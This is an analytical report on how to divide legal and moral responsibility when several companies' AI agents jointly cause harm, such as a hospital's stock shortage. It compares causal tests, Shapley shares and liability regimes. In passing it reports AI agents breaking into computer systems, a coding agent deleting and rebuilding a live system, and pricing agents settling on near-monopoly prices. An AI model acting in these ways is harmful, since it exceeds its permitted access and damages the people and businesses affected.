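The simplest is the but-for test, under which a firm's large order caused the shortage only if the hospital would have received its 20 units without it. Replacing any one large order with an ordinary one would not have helped, so no firm's order was a but-for cause, and each firm is right when it gives this as its excuse.

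Legal scholars developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test partly for such cases, and Porter and colleagues define a cause the same way. Halpern (2014) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the set may contain only events that actually happened. If the remaining firm buys at least its usual 10 units, three large orders are sufficient for the shortage but two are not. Each firm belongs to three such sets of three, so all four are causes.

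That removes the excuse, but a yes-or-no test cannot say how much each firm contributed. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure they call the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

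In the hospital example, if one of the four large orders had been for 10 units, each of the other three would have been decisive. So k is 1 and each firm's degree is 1/2. The four degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. If only three firms had raised their orders, each would have had a degree of 1, for a total of 3. Extra participants therefore lower everyone's degree, and a firm could look less responsible merely because a fourth buyer had behaved the same way. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly" naive and mentions alternatives, such as letting the degree fall faster as k rises or giving more weight to larger participants.

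A court that wants to divide a bill needs shares that add up to 1. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, obtain them from the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a group's joint gain or cost among its members. Imagine that the firms join a group one at a time, in random order, and that each firm that joins agrees to order 10 units. At some point the group becomes large enough to prevent the shortage, and the firm that has just joined gets the credit. A firm's share is the fraction of all possible orders of joining in which this happens:

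share = orderings in which the firm's arrival makes prevention possible / all orderings

Here it takes two firms to prevent the shortage, so the credit always goes to whichever joins second. Four firms can join in 24 orders, and each firm is second in 6 of them, so each firm's share is 1/4. The shares add up to 1, with some exceptions, such as when even all the participants together could not have prevented the outcome.

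### The same orders in a chain

In a variation of this case, the only change is what the feed responds to. It now signals scarcity after a large order and stops when an ordinary one follows. A news report leads the first agent to raise its order, and each later agent raises its order only because the previous one did. The four firms have the same software and instructions as before, and they again order 30 units each.

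If the first firm had ordered 10 units, none of the others would have raised their orders. If the second had ordered 10, only the first order would have been large. If the third had ordered 10, there would have been only two large orders, and the hospital would have received its supply. Each of the first three firms is therefore a but-for cause, and the excuse that was true in the previous case is false for them. The fourth firm can still use it, because three large orders were already in when its turn came.

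The NESS test is also hard to apply to the fourth firm. Halpern describes a woman, Pamela, who drinks poisoned tea but dies of a gunshot before the poison can work. The poison and her drinking it seem sufficient for her death, so the poisoner seems to count as a cause under the test, although the shot killed her. The legal scholar Richard Wright replies that the poison was sufficient only if she was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that the test does not define "sufficient", so it cannot settle the point.

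The fourth firm is like the poisoner. By the time it ordered 30 units, the supplier had only 10 left, and the firm received those 10. It would have received the same 10 with its usual order, so its large order did not reduce what the hospital received. Yet the first, second and fourth large orders still look like a sufficient set.

The fourth firm's degree of responsibility depends on how detailed our description of events is. If we record only the orders, its degree is 1/2, because its order would have been decisive if the third firm's had been small. If we also record what the supplier delivered to each firm, the degree drops to 0. Chockler and Halpern find the same thing when two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first. The child whose rock arrives second counts as a cause only if the description leaves out which rock hit. Halpern considers this an advantage, since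 the argument is then about which description of the world is better. Baier and colleagues are less satisfied with it. They would hold both children responsible, just as most people would hold two assassins responsible if they fired at the same moment, whichever bullet arrived first.

| Test or measure | All four react to a news report | Each reacts to the previous order |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No firm is a cause | The first three are causes |
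| NESS test | All four are causes | The first three are causes; the fourth is disputed |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1/2 each, total 2 | 1 for each of the first three; 1/2 or 0 for the fourth |
| Shapley value | 1/4 each, total 1 | 1/3 for each of the first three; 0 for the fourth |

The Shapley value changes because each of the first three firms could now have prevented the shortage alone. Baier and colleagues give a similar example in which four bystanders at a car accident can each save one of three victims, but only the first helps. If the other three would have stood by whatever happened, each has a share of 1/3. But if the fourth would have followed the third's example, the third bystander's share rises to 2/3.

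This is reasonable for bystanders, who can see one another and know they may be setting an example. It is stranger for purchasing agents. The fourth firm's share falls from a quarter to nothing because of its place in a queue, which may have depended on whose software checked the feed a second earlier. None of the firms chose its place or knew there was a queue. The measures are consistent in how they calculate how much each order mattered, but a firm's result can differ between the two cases even when its conduct is the same. An investigator who wanted to use any of these measures would also need a record of what each agent was reacting to.

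The premise is false for every firm in the first case and true for three firms in the second, at least as far as influence goes. No firm could tell in advance which case it was in.

### Who is on the list and what they knew

A Shapley value also depends on whom we include. The supplier, acting alone, could have prevented the shortage by reserving 20 units for the hospital. If we add it as a fifth participant, it gets the credit whenever it joins first or second, which happens in 2/5 of all orderings. The four firms divide the remaining 3/5 equally, so each firm's share falls from 25% to 15%, although no firm acted differently. The same reasoning would apply to a vendor that had sold all four firms their agents.

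The mathematics cannot determine who belongs on the list. The supplier would reply that it had no duty to ration its customers, and the vendor that it had no duty to protect a hospital it had never heard of. A court would have to decide whether they are right before calculating anything. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternatives, both of which seem necessary for moral judgements. Baier and colleagues avoid the word "blameworthiness" for a similar reason.

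Chockler and Halpern do account for what people knew, through a measure they call degree of blame. It is the average of a person's degree of responsibility across all the situations that person thought possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which, the person with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

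The same can be done for one of the four firms. Suppose it believes that each of the other three agents has a 50% chance of raising its order, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two do so is 37.5%, in which case the firm's own large order would be decisive. The chance that all three do so is 12.5%, in which case its degree of responsibility would be 1/2. Its degree of blame for raising its order is therefore

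0.375 × 1 + 0.125 × 1/2 ≈ 0.44

The calculation also weakens the firm's excuse. When the firm increases its order, the chance that the hospital gets nothing rises from 12.5% to 50%. The firm can truthfully say afterwards that its order made no difference, but at the time of the decision the order greatly increased the risk.

If the firm instead believes that its competitors still employ cautious human buyers, each with a 5% chance of ordering more, its degree of blame is less than 0.01. If it knows that all the agents react to the same feed in the same way, the other three are certain to raise their orders. Its degree of blame is then 1/2, although its choice no longer affects the risk. Any one firm can make less difference by being careful when the agents are more alike.

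The firm's blame therefore depends largely on what it believed, or should have believed. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. She did not know about this side effect, so she is not to blame given what she believed, but a lawyer would argue that she should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. A purchasing firm can now read the literature too. Reid and colleagues warn organisations that failures can emerge between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. A firm that has read this can hardly call such a failure unforeseeable. But its blame depends mostly on how likely a competitor's agent was to raise its order, and the firm still has no way to learn whether that chance is 5% or 50%.

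### An impossibility theorem

All these measures assume that some division of responsibility would be acceptable. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that sometimes none would be, however good the records. They consider groups of people and AI agents in which influence runs in a loop, for example when a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose notes go back to the diagnostic program. Any fair division of responsibility, they propose, must satisfy four axioms:

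1. **Attributability:** only those who affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
2. **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability that person or agent could have assigned to the outcome, given what it did and knew.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is larger than some fixed minimum.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Their measure of an AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers. The first is how much of the agent's behaviour falls outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. In their medical example, the diagnostic program scores 0.30 × 0.85, or about 0.26, and the treatment program scores 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.18. Λ is the lowest score among the AI agents in the loop.

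Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the joint outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because everyone in it depends on an AI agent whose behaviour they can only partly predict. By the foreseeability axiom, nobody's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − Λ either. For some outcomes, only the n members of the loop had any effect, so the shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, that total is less than 1, and completeness fails. The contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom.

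Their clearest example, which uses invented figures, is a trading firm with ten people and eight trading agents, where the smallest loop has three members. The threshold for Λ is therefore 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. At first Λ is 0.62, and the ceilings add up to 1.14, enough to assign all the responsibility. When Tibebu and Shemtaga raise the agents' autonomy until Λ is 0.70, each ceiling is 0.30 and the total is 0.90, so 10% of the responsibility cannot go to anyone.

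Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that above the threshold, audits and oversight boards cannot close the gap unless they also make the agents less autonomous. If the theorem held for real systems, an organisation would have to accept less autonomous agents, leave some responsibility unassigned, or assign it to people who did not cause or could not foresee the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that responsibility might instead attach to groups, perhaps using a version of the Shapley value.

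### Where the theorem fails

The theorem covers only loops that contain at least one person, so it does not apply to the purchasing agents in the hospital example, whose loop has none. This may not be a serious limit, since the argument for the ceiling hardly depends on the human member, and Tibebu and Shemtaga state a similar result for pairs of AI agents.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also say that a system without loops is always governable, however autonomous its agents. The version of the hospital example with a news report has no loop, because the agents react to the report and not to one another. Yet if all four agents are certain to raise their orders, no single firm affects the outcome. The attributability axiom then gives each firm a share of 0, so the shares cannot add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga exclude such cases by assuming that an agent can foresee an outcome if and only if the agent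 affects it. But responsibility is hardest to divide in a case like this one, where every firm that understood the market could have foreseen the shortage and no single firm affected it.

The threshold also rises with the number of participants, from 0.67 in a loop of three to 0.90 in a loop of ten, because ten people with low ceilings can cover more of the total than three can. The theorem therefore makes it easier to assign all the responsibility when more people are involved, which is the opposite of what Thompson and Nissenbaum worried about.

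A deeper problem is that the foreseeability axiom uses the probability of harm as a limit on a person's share of responsibility. If a man throws a brick off a bridge, knowing that it has a 10% chance of hitting a car, and it does, his share is at most 10%. If nobody else affected the outcome, the other 90% belongs to no one. The axioms therefore conflict even when there is only one person, no loop and no AI. Most people would hold the man entirely responsible, even though he knew the accident was unlikely. The axiom also rules out strict liability from the start, so the theorem cannot show that strict liability would fail.

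The step from autonomy to foresight appears to be mistaken. (This objection is this report's own and does not come from a published critique.) Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a member of the loop has only limited information about what the autonomous agents will do, and infer that the member can give the outcome only a limited probability. But information measures how much someone can improve on a guess, and the guess may already be good. Suppose the hospital goes without in 90% of all scarcity alerts. A firm that knows this and nothing else about the other agents can foresee a shortage with probability 0.9. If Λ is 0.70, the theorem's ceiling would be 0.30. With three such firms, the true limits on their shares add up to 2.7, so the shares can easily add up to 1.

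The paper's appendix contains an inequality that would have avoided this. It limits a person's foresight to the outcome's ordinary probability plus a term that depends on information:

foresight ≤ P(outcome) + √(information / 2)

The ceiling of 1 − Λ omits the first term. Even for a participant with no information, the inequality allows a foresight of 0.9 if the outcome happens 90% of the time. If the outcome happens 1% of the time, it allows only 0.01, so three uninformed participants could cover at most 3% of the responsibility. Whether the shares can add up to 1 therefore depends heavily on how common the outcome is, which the theorem does not include.

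The claim that responsibility can always be divided below the threshold has a related gap, because a high ceiling does not mean that anyone's foresight reaches it. Tibebu and Shemtaga try to fill this gap with the NESS test, which they say divides responsibility completely among the causes. As Halpern describes it, the test only sorts events into causes and non-causes, without assigning shares of responsibility.

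Tibebu and Shemtaga's simulations cannot settle any of this, because they calculated the unassigned share from the theorem's own formula. Across 3,000 random groups of people and agents, that share was positive in exactly the cases the theorem predicts, but the formula made this result almost certain. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the experiments check only the internal consistency of the model. To apply it to a real system, someone would have to measure the autonomy of the agents in it.

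For some outcomes, it is impossible both to limit each party's responsibility to what it could foresee and to assign all the responsibility to someone. We do not usually insist on both. Matthias observes that when a rover falls into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a slow radio link, we do not search for a culprit, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. A hospital that runs out of a medical product may be less willing to accept this approach, particularly when four firms have the missing units in their warehouses.

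## Holding deployers liable without dividing the causes

Courts often order someone to pay for a loss without working out how much each party contributed to it. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver's employer pays, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If a glass bottle explodes in a customer's hand, the manufacturer usually pays, even if nobody learns what went wrong in the factory. The best defence of deployer-based accountability starts from cases like these. A court or legislature could decide that the four firms should pay for the hospital's shortage, even if nobody can divide it fairly by cause.

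### The argument from choice

The moral case for making deployers pay does not depend on a decisive cause or a foreseeable result:

1. A deployer chooses to put its agent into an open environment.
2. It benefits from doing so.
3. It can limit what its agent does there.
4. The people harmed often had no such choice, benefit or control.
5. It is therefore fair for the deployer to bear some of the resulting risk, including the risk of combinations that nobody foresaw.

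The premise about choice holds for most companies, but for fewer than it seems. A firm may have installed its purchasing agent before its competitors replaced their human buyers with agents. It could still switch the agent off, though that gets harder as competitors come to rely on theirs. Some companies never decide to use an agent, because an employee starts one without telling anyone. In that case the company has at most chosen lax controls.

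Each firm benefits because it secures extra stock during a shortage. The vendor that sold it the agent also benefits, which is a reason for firms to share the cost with vendors, but not a reason to leave it with the hospital.

Each firm can cap only its own orders. If all four capped theirs at 20 units, the hospital would get its supply, but one firm's cap would achieve nothing if the other three ordered 30 each. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) warns about blaming people who had no means of preventing a failure. Amazon's coding agent Kiro once deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage that Amazon attributed to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The warning applies well to individual employees but less to a company that decides what its agents may do, unless the company is small and uses an agent whose ordering rule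 it cannot change.

The more serious problem is that the argument applies equally to people. A human buyer who stocks up in a shortage also chooses to do so, benefits from it and could have held back, yet the law rarely makes that buyer compensate those who arrive too late to buy any. A defender could reply that agents react faster and more alike than people, but that would justify special rules for some markets, hardly for every agent. The argument is a good way to decide who should pay for a loss if there is some other reason to think the loss deserves compensation.

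### Negligence and California's AB 316

Negligence law gives such a reason when someone has been careless. A claimant generally has to prove a breach of duty that caused the harm and a legally recognised injury, according to *Panel* (Keith, 2026), which reports on an October discussion in Washington. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the audience that lawyers would pursue their companies, not the model.

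American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose that in a shortage the hospital can buy 20 units elsewhere for an extra €80,000. If a firm thinks each of the other three agents has a 50% chance of raising its order, its own large order increases the chance of a shortage from 12.5% to 50%. Ordering 10 units instead would prevent an expected loss of 0.375 × €80,000, or €30,000, so the firm looks careless if this precaution would have cost it less than that and it didn't take it. But if the other three agents are certain to raise their orders, ordering 10 units prevents nothing, and no firm has to take the precaution under the same test.

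Foreseeability should become easier to prove with time. The Cyprus Mail makes this point about AI agents that break into computer systems, and it applies to shortages too, since a firm might plausibly be surprised by the first shortage but not by the fifth.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the system autonomously caused the harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which is about right. The four purchasing firms would not need the forbidden defence, because each would argue that its order made no difference and that three other companies did the same. AB 316 allows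 both arguments.

Courts can treat an order as a cause of harm even if the harm would have happened without it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, describes three people who independently and carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain. The car rolls over the edge, although the weight of any two of them would have been enough. Each person counts as a cause. The hospital's case is similar, since there were four large orders and three would have been enough.

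Unlike the people leaning on the car, who were careless with someone else's property, the purchasing firms merely bought goods that were for sale. Courts in common-law countries rarely allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, and buying stock that another customer wanted is normally just competition. California's general rule, set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* analysis, makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, but the hospital would still have to show what ordinary care required of a buyer. A physically harmed patient would have a more recognisable injury but would have to prove a longer chain of events.

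The hospital would therefore probably lose a negligence claim even if the judge accepted that all four firms had caused the shortage, because it could not show that any of them had committed a legal wrong. A legislature could create one, for instance by requiring firms to cap automated orders for medical products during a shortage.

### Strict and vicarious liability

Under strict liability, defendants are liable whether or not they were careless. Common-law courts apply it to activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however careful people are. The claimant must still show that the activity caused the harm, and that the harm was of the kind that makes the activity dangerous.

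Courts are unlikely to impose strict liability for automated stock-keeping, as they do for the use of dynamite, but a legislature could impose it on deployers in a narrow area, such as agents that buy essential medical products. The hospital would no longer have to prove what each firm should have known about its competitors' software. But a firm would also be liable if it had raised its order for a good reason, such as supplying clinics that were about to run out.

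Vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer pay for harm its delivery driver causes, fits software badly because US agency law, as Dickinson Wright explains, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not a legal agent. When a firm uses a software agent to make purchases, the agent's actions are therefore legally the firm's own. Nearly every US state has also adopted a statute under which an electronic agent's order can bind the firm even if no person reviewed it.

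This is stricter than vicarious liability, because a firm cannot argue that the agent went beyond its job. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, when it told a British Columbia tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal disagreed and awarded a passenger C$812 for the chatbot's wrong advice about a bereavement fare. However, neither doctrine gives the hospital a claim, because treating an ordinary purchase as the firm's own does not make it wrongful.

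Medsker and Virmani think the Air Canada case shows how rarely accountability works. The case had a discrete harm, an identifiable victim, a simple chain of causes and a competent tribunal. They are right that the hospital's case is different, but they underestimate how much experience courts have with harms that several parties caused.

### One loss and four defendants

Suppose a new statute makes firms strictly liable for a shortage if their agents raised their orders. Under joint and several liability, the hospital could collect the full €80,000 from any one of the four firms. That firm could then seek contribution from the other three, and would recover €20,000 from each if the court divided the loss equally. The firms would still have to argue over how to divide the loss, which is a difficult question, but they would do so after the hospital had been paid.

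Joint liability also determines who bears the loss if a deployer is bankrupt or untraceable. If the hospital can find only three of the four firms, it still collects the full €80,000, and those three pay about €26,667 each. If each firm were liable only for its own quarter, the hospital would receive €60,000. Joint liability therefore suits open networks, but it makes the firms that identify their agents pay for those that don't. Many US states have limited joint liability to make it fairer. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as the hospital's extra costs, but each pays only its own share of non-economic ones, such as pain.

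The imagined statute would also correct a weakness in negligence law. The table compares the expected harm one firm prevents by ordering 10 units instead of 30 with the expected payment it avoids, assuming the firms that raised their orders split the loss equally.

| Chance that each other agent raises its order | Expected harm the firm prevents | Expected payment the firm avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €570 | €190 |
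| 50% | €30,000 | €12,500 |
| 100% | €0 | €20,000 |

In the last row, no firm acting alone can help the hospital, yet each can save €20,000 by ordering less. If two firms do so, the hospital gets its supply. In the other rows, the payment is smaller than the harm prevented, so the rule deters too little. The rule also fails whenever the extra stock is worth more to a firm than the payment.

Market-share liability deals with a different kind of uncertainty, about whose product caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer or other illnesses after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and years later the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The Supreme Court of California let them sue manufacturers that together represented a substantial share of the market, and made each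 liable for damages in proportion to its market share.

The hospital knows who bought the stock, so it does not need this rule against the four firms. The rule would be more useful if hundreds of agents had caused a shortage and most of their records were gone. A court could then divide the loss by each vendor's share of the agents sold, or by each firm's share of the extra orders. But the manufacturers of DES all sold the same harmful drug, while purchasing agents differ and may be harmless on their own. US courts have mostly refused to extend *Sindell* to products that are not interchangeable.

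### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability falls mainly on whoever made the agent rather than on the deployer. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A firm that develops an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the directive covers some deployers. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

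The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless a later update or continued learning substantially modifies them. Member states must pass their own laws by the same date, and many have been slow. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that only Hungary had done so. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that the Irish government still expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

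The hospital could not claim under these rules anyway, because only natural persons can. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of data not used for work. A patient injured by the shortage could sue a vendor but would have to show that the purchasing agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect.

The directive requires courts to consider how a product could foreseeably be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it, as in a smart home. It is doubtful that four competitors' agents are "used together" merely because they read the same feed. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. But an agent that orders 30 units in a shortage is behaving as its vendor designed it to.

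If the patient did establish a defect, the remaining rules would favour the patient. The vendor could not reduce its liability by pointing to the acts of third parties, such as the other three firms' orders. If several companies were liable, they would be jointly liable, and no contract could exclude their liability to the patient. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, and the patient showed that the defect, the causal link or both were likely, the court would have to presume what the patient had shown to be likely.

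A vendor can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time. An interaction between agents that no laboratory had observed might qualify, although member states may exclude this defence for certain products. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software as a product too, but Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the Commission's final report is not due until late 2027.

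The EU has no equivalent for claims based on fault, which include most claims against deployers. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 and left such claims to national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

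### Agents that choose other agents

Delegation between agents raises a different problem. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that it makes product liability, vicarious liability and joint liability all hard to apply. In her example, an agent built by Company X hands part of a task to Company Y's agent, which in turn calls on Company Z's. No person chose the combination, and the deployer may not know that Y and Z were involved.

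In US product law, a company that supplies a sound component is usually not liable if somebody else builds it into a defective product, unless the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it. Srinivasan objects that this rule assumes fixed parts and a known assembler, whereas agents choose their "parts" while running. The EU directive partly addresses this by making a manufacturer liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the connection, even if a third party supplied the component. Making the connection technically possible, or not prohibiting it, does not count as consent.

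If X's agent picks helpers from a list that X has approved, X is probably liable for their defects, but X may not be liable if the agent finds them on the open web. This gives X a perverse incentive not to vet helpers. An injured person could argue that an agent that uses unsafe helpers is itself defective, or could sue the helper's manufacturer, if the manufacturer exists as a company and can be found.

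Srinivasan also writes that vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions. That is too strict, because employers can be liable even for acts they had forbidden if those acts fell within the job. Another company's agent is more like an independent contractor, and a firm usually isn't liable for a contractor's mistakes. But a firm is liable for choosing a contractor carelessly, and one that lets its software engage unknown agents without any checks has arguably done that.

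AB 316, she adds, does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence that the AI did it, but its wording covers all of them, since each developed or used a system. They can still blame one another, and her concern about evidence is justified here. Under joint liability, a claimant does not have to divide the loss but must still name the defendants and show that each was involved. Without a record of the handovers, a claimant may be unable to do either. The EU directive helps a little, because courts must presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires.

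Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs at each handover, verifiable identities, and rules that allocate liability between developers. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. That would work well for X, Y and Z, where one agent started the chain. The four purchasing agents have no coordinator, so the presumption would not make anyone primarily responsible.

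### Parallel conduct in competition law

Competition law is where courts have most often dealt with firms that cause harm by watching one another. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation. Neither law prohibits a firm from observing its competitors' prices and adjusting its own. So if two petrol stations face each other across a road and neither undercuts the other, they have not broken the law, even though drivers pay more.

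The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied are an example of this gap. Each simulated firm asked its agent for long-run profit, and the agents exchanged no messages. An authority could find that two lawful policies together produced a price close to a monopoly's. It would still find no agreement between the firms.

An authority could, however, investigate competitors that gave confidential data to the same pricing service and knew that the others did too, though using the same vendor's agent is not enough by itself. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered travel agencies whose common booking system had sent them a message about capping discounts. It held that agencies that knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice.

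The hospital would face the same obstacle, because the four firms never agreed to buy up the stock. Agreeing to limit their orders might even bring them under suspicion, since they would be competitors coordinating their purchases. Authorities can permit such cooperation. In April 2020, during the Covid pandemic, the European Commission gave pharmaceutical manufacturers written assurance that they could cooperate to prevent shortages of hospital medicines.

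### The 2026 breaches and the American bills

The break-ins by AI agents that became public in 2026 are a more immediate test of existing law. The Cyprus Mail lists possible claimants, including the companies attacked, customers whose data leaked and shareholders. They could sue the developer, the deployer or the company that suffered the breach. The defendants could then sue one another, much as a shop that sold a faulty product can sue the manufacturer.

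Negligence is the most likely basis for such claims. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is harder to use because it requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when software breaks in without anyone meaning it to. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he does not plan to sue OpenAI. Dickinson Wright reports that a non-profit organisation has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and that Florida's attorney general has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

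These are relatively easy cases for holding deployers accountable, because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and has acknowledged much of what they did. A judgment against it would give little guidance on cases where the agents belong to hundreds of unconnected customers.

Congress is considering a clearer rule, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

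The bill remains a proposal, as does Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identified bipartisan opportunities for AI laws but called their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle to pass AI laws, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

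Neither standard in the Hawley–Murphy bill would apply to the hospital's shortage, because it involved no hacking. Hawley has also backed a broader bill with Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act. Hawley's office says in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that the act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over harm the systems cause.

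Meanwhile, contracts are moving costs in the other direction. Dickinson Wright points to a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause does not bind the hospital, which never signed it, but it can determine whether a purchasing firm that has paid damages can recover anything from its vendor. If the firm cannot, the vendor loses much of its financial reason to fix the agent, although it is the only party that can change the software for all customers at once. Large buyers may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small firm probably has to accept the vendor's terms or go without the agent.

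### Insurance and compensation funds

A victim with a legal right to compensation can collect little from a deployer with no money. Legislatures often address this problem by making insurance compulsory, as most countries do for drivers. Every deployer would pay a premium, and its insurer would pay the victim. The insurer would also have a reason to charge less for an agent with a hard limit on its orders, so deployers would still have some incentive to take care.

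Keith reports that the Washington panel discussed a more ambitious model, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for accidents at US nuclear power plants. Under the Act, each plant's operator buys private insurance, which covered about $500 million per site in 2024. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors, including those that had nothing to do with the accident, must contribute afterwards, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The industry's liability ends at the combined total, around $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any costs beyond that.

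In a serious accident, operators also give up many of their usual defences, and the coverage extends to suppliers and contractors, so victims do not have to work out whether a valve, a contractor or the plant's staff was to blame. Because one operator's accident can cost all the others money, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry founded an institute whose members inspect one another's plants.

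For agents, the first layer could be each deployer's own policy and the second a levy on all deployers in a sector after a large loss. In the hospital example, the fund could pay the €80,000 without deciding which of the four orders mattered. It could charge every buyer of the medical product equally, but then a firm that capped its orders would pay as much as one that did not. It would be better to use the purchasing records to charge firms more if their agents had raised their orders. That would again require estimating each firm's share in causing the loss, but an approximate share is good enough for setting a premium.

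The nuclear comparison is weaker when it comes to identifying the operators. The United States has fewer than a hundred large reactors, all licensed and impossible to hide, while anyone can start an agent at home. Motor insurance handles this problem better. EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles, and insured drivers typically fund it through their premiums. A similar fund, paid for by deployers that had identified themselves, could cover harm from untraceable agents.

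Insurance would also be difficult to price. The panel's experts noted that AI changes quickly and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. An insurer can cover thousands of drivers because they do not all crash on the same day. If thousands of purchasing agents react to a false scarcity signal in the same hour, the claims arrive together and may exceed the insurer's reserves. This risk is a reason for a levy after the event or a public guarantee. A cap on liability, however, as in the nuclear scheme, leaves any loss above the cap with victims or taxpayers.

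The EU's product liability directive allows such funds. If victims go unpaid because no one is liable or the liable companies are insolvent, member states may use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money. These schemes would cover only injuries from defective products, so a fund for the hospital would need its own law.

### Paying for harm and stopping it

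Liability can deter as well as compensate. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley predicts that AI companies would take more care over training if they knew they would have to pay for what their agents did. That is plausible where a company can see which change would reduce its bill. The purchasing firms at least know they could cap their orders. A firm charged a levy for an interaction it could not reconstruct might treat the levy as a tax and leave its agents unchanged.

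A victim can also be compensated without anyone explaining what happened. A strict liability claim can succeed without proof of who behaved badly, and a no-fault fund may settle a claim without investigating why four agents ordered so much. The hospital would be compensated, but on Bovens's definition nobody would have been held to account, because no firm had to explain its conduct and no forum judged it.

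A damages claim also cannot interrupt the orders. A court can issue an injunction, and Florida has asked for one against OpenAI, but a judge needs a defendant to address it to and usually at least several hours. The purchasing agents have four owners and act within a few minutes. Even if a fund paid the hospital the next day, the agents would still be connected to the same feed and could buy up the supplier's next delivery.

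## The agent, the delegation chain or the combined system as the unit

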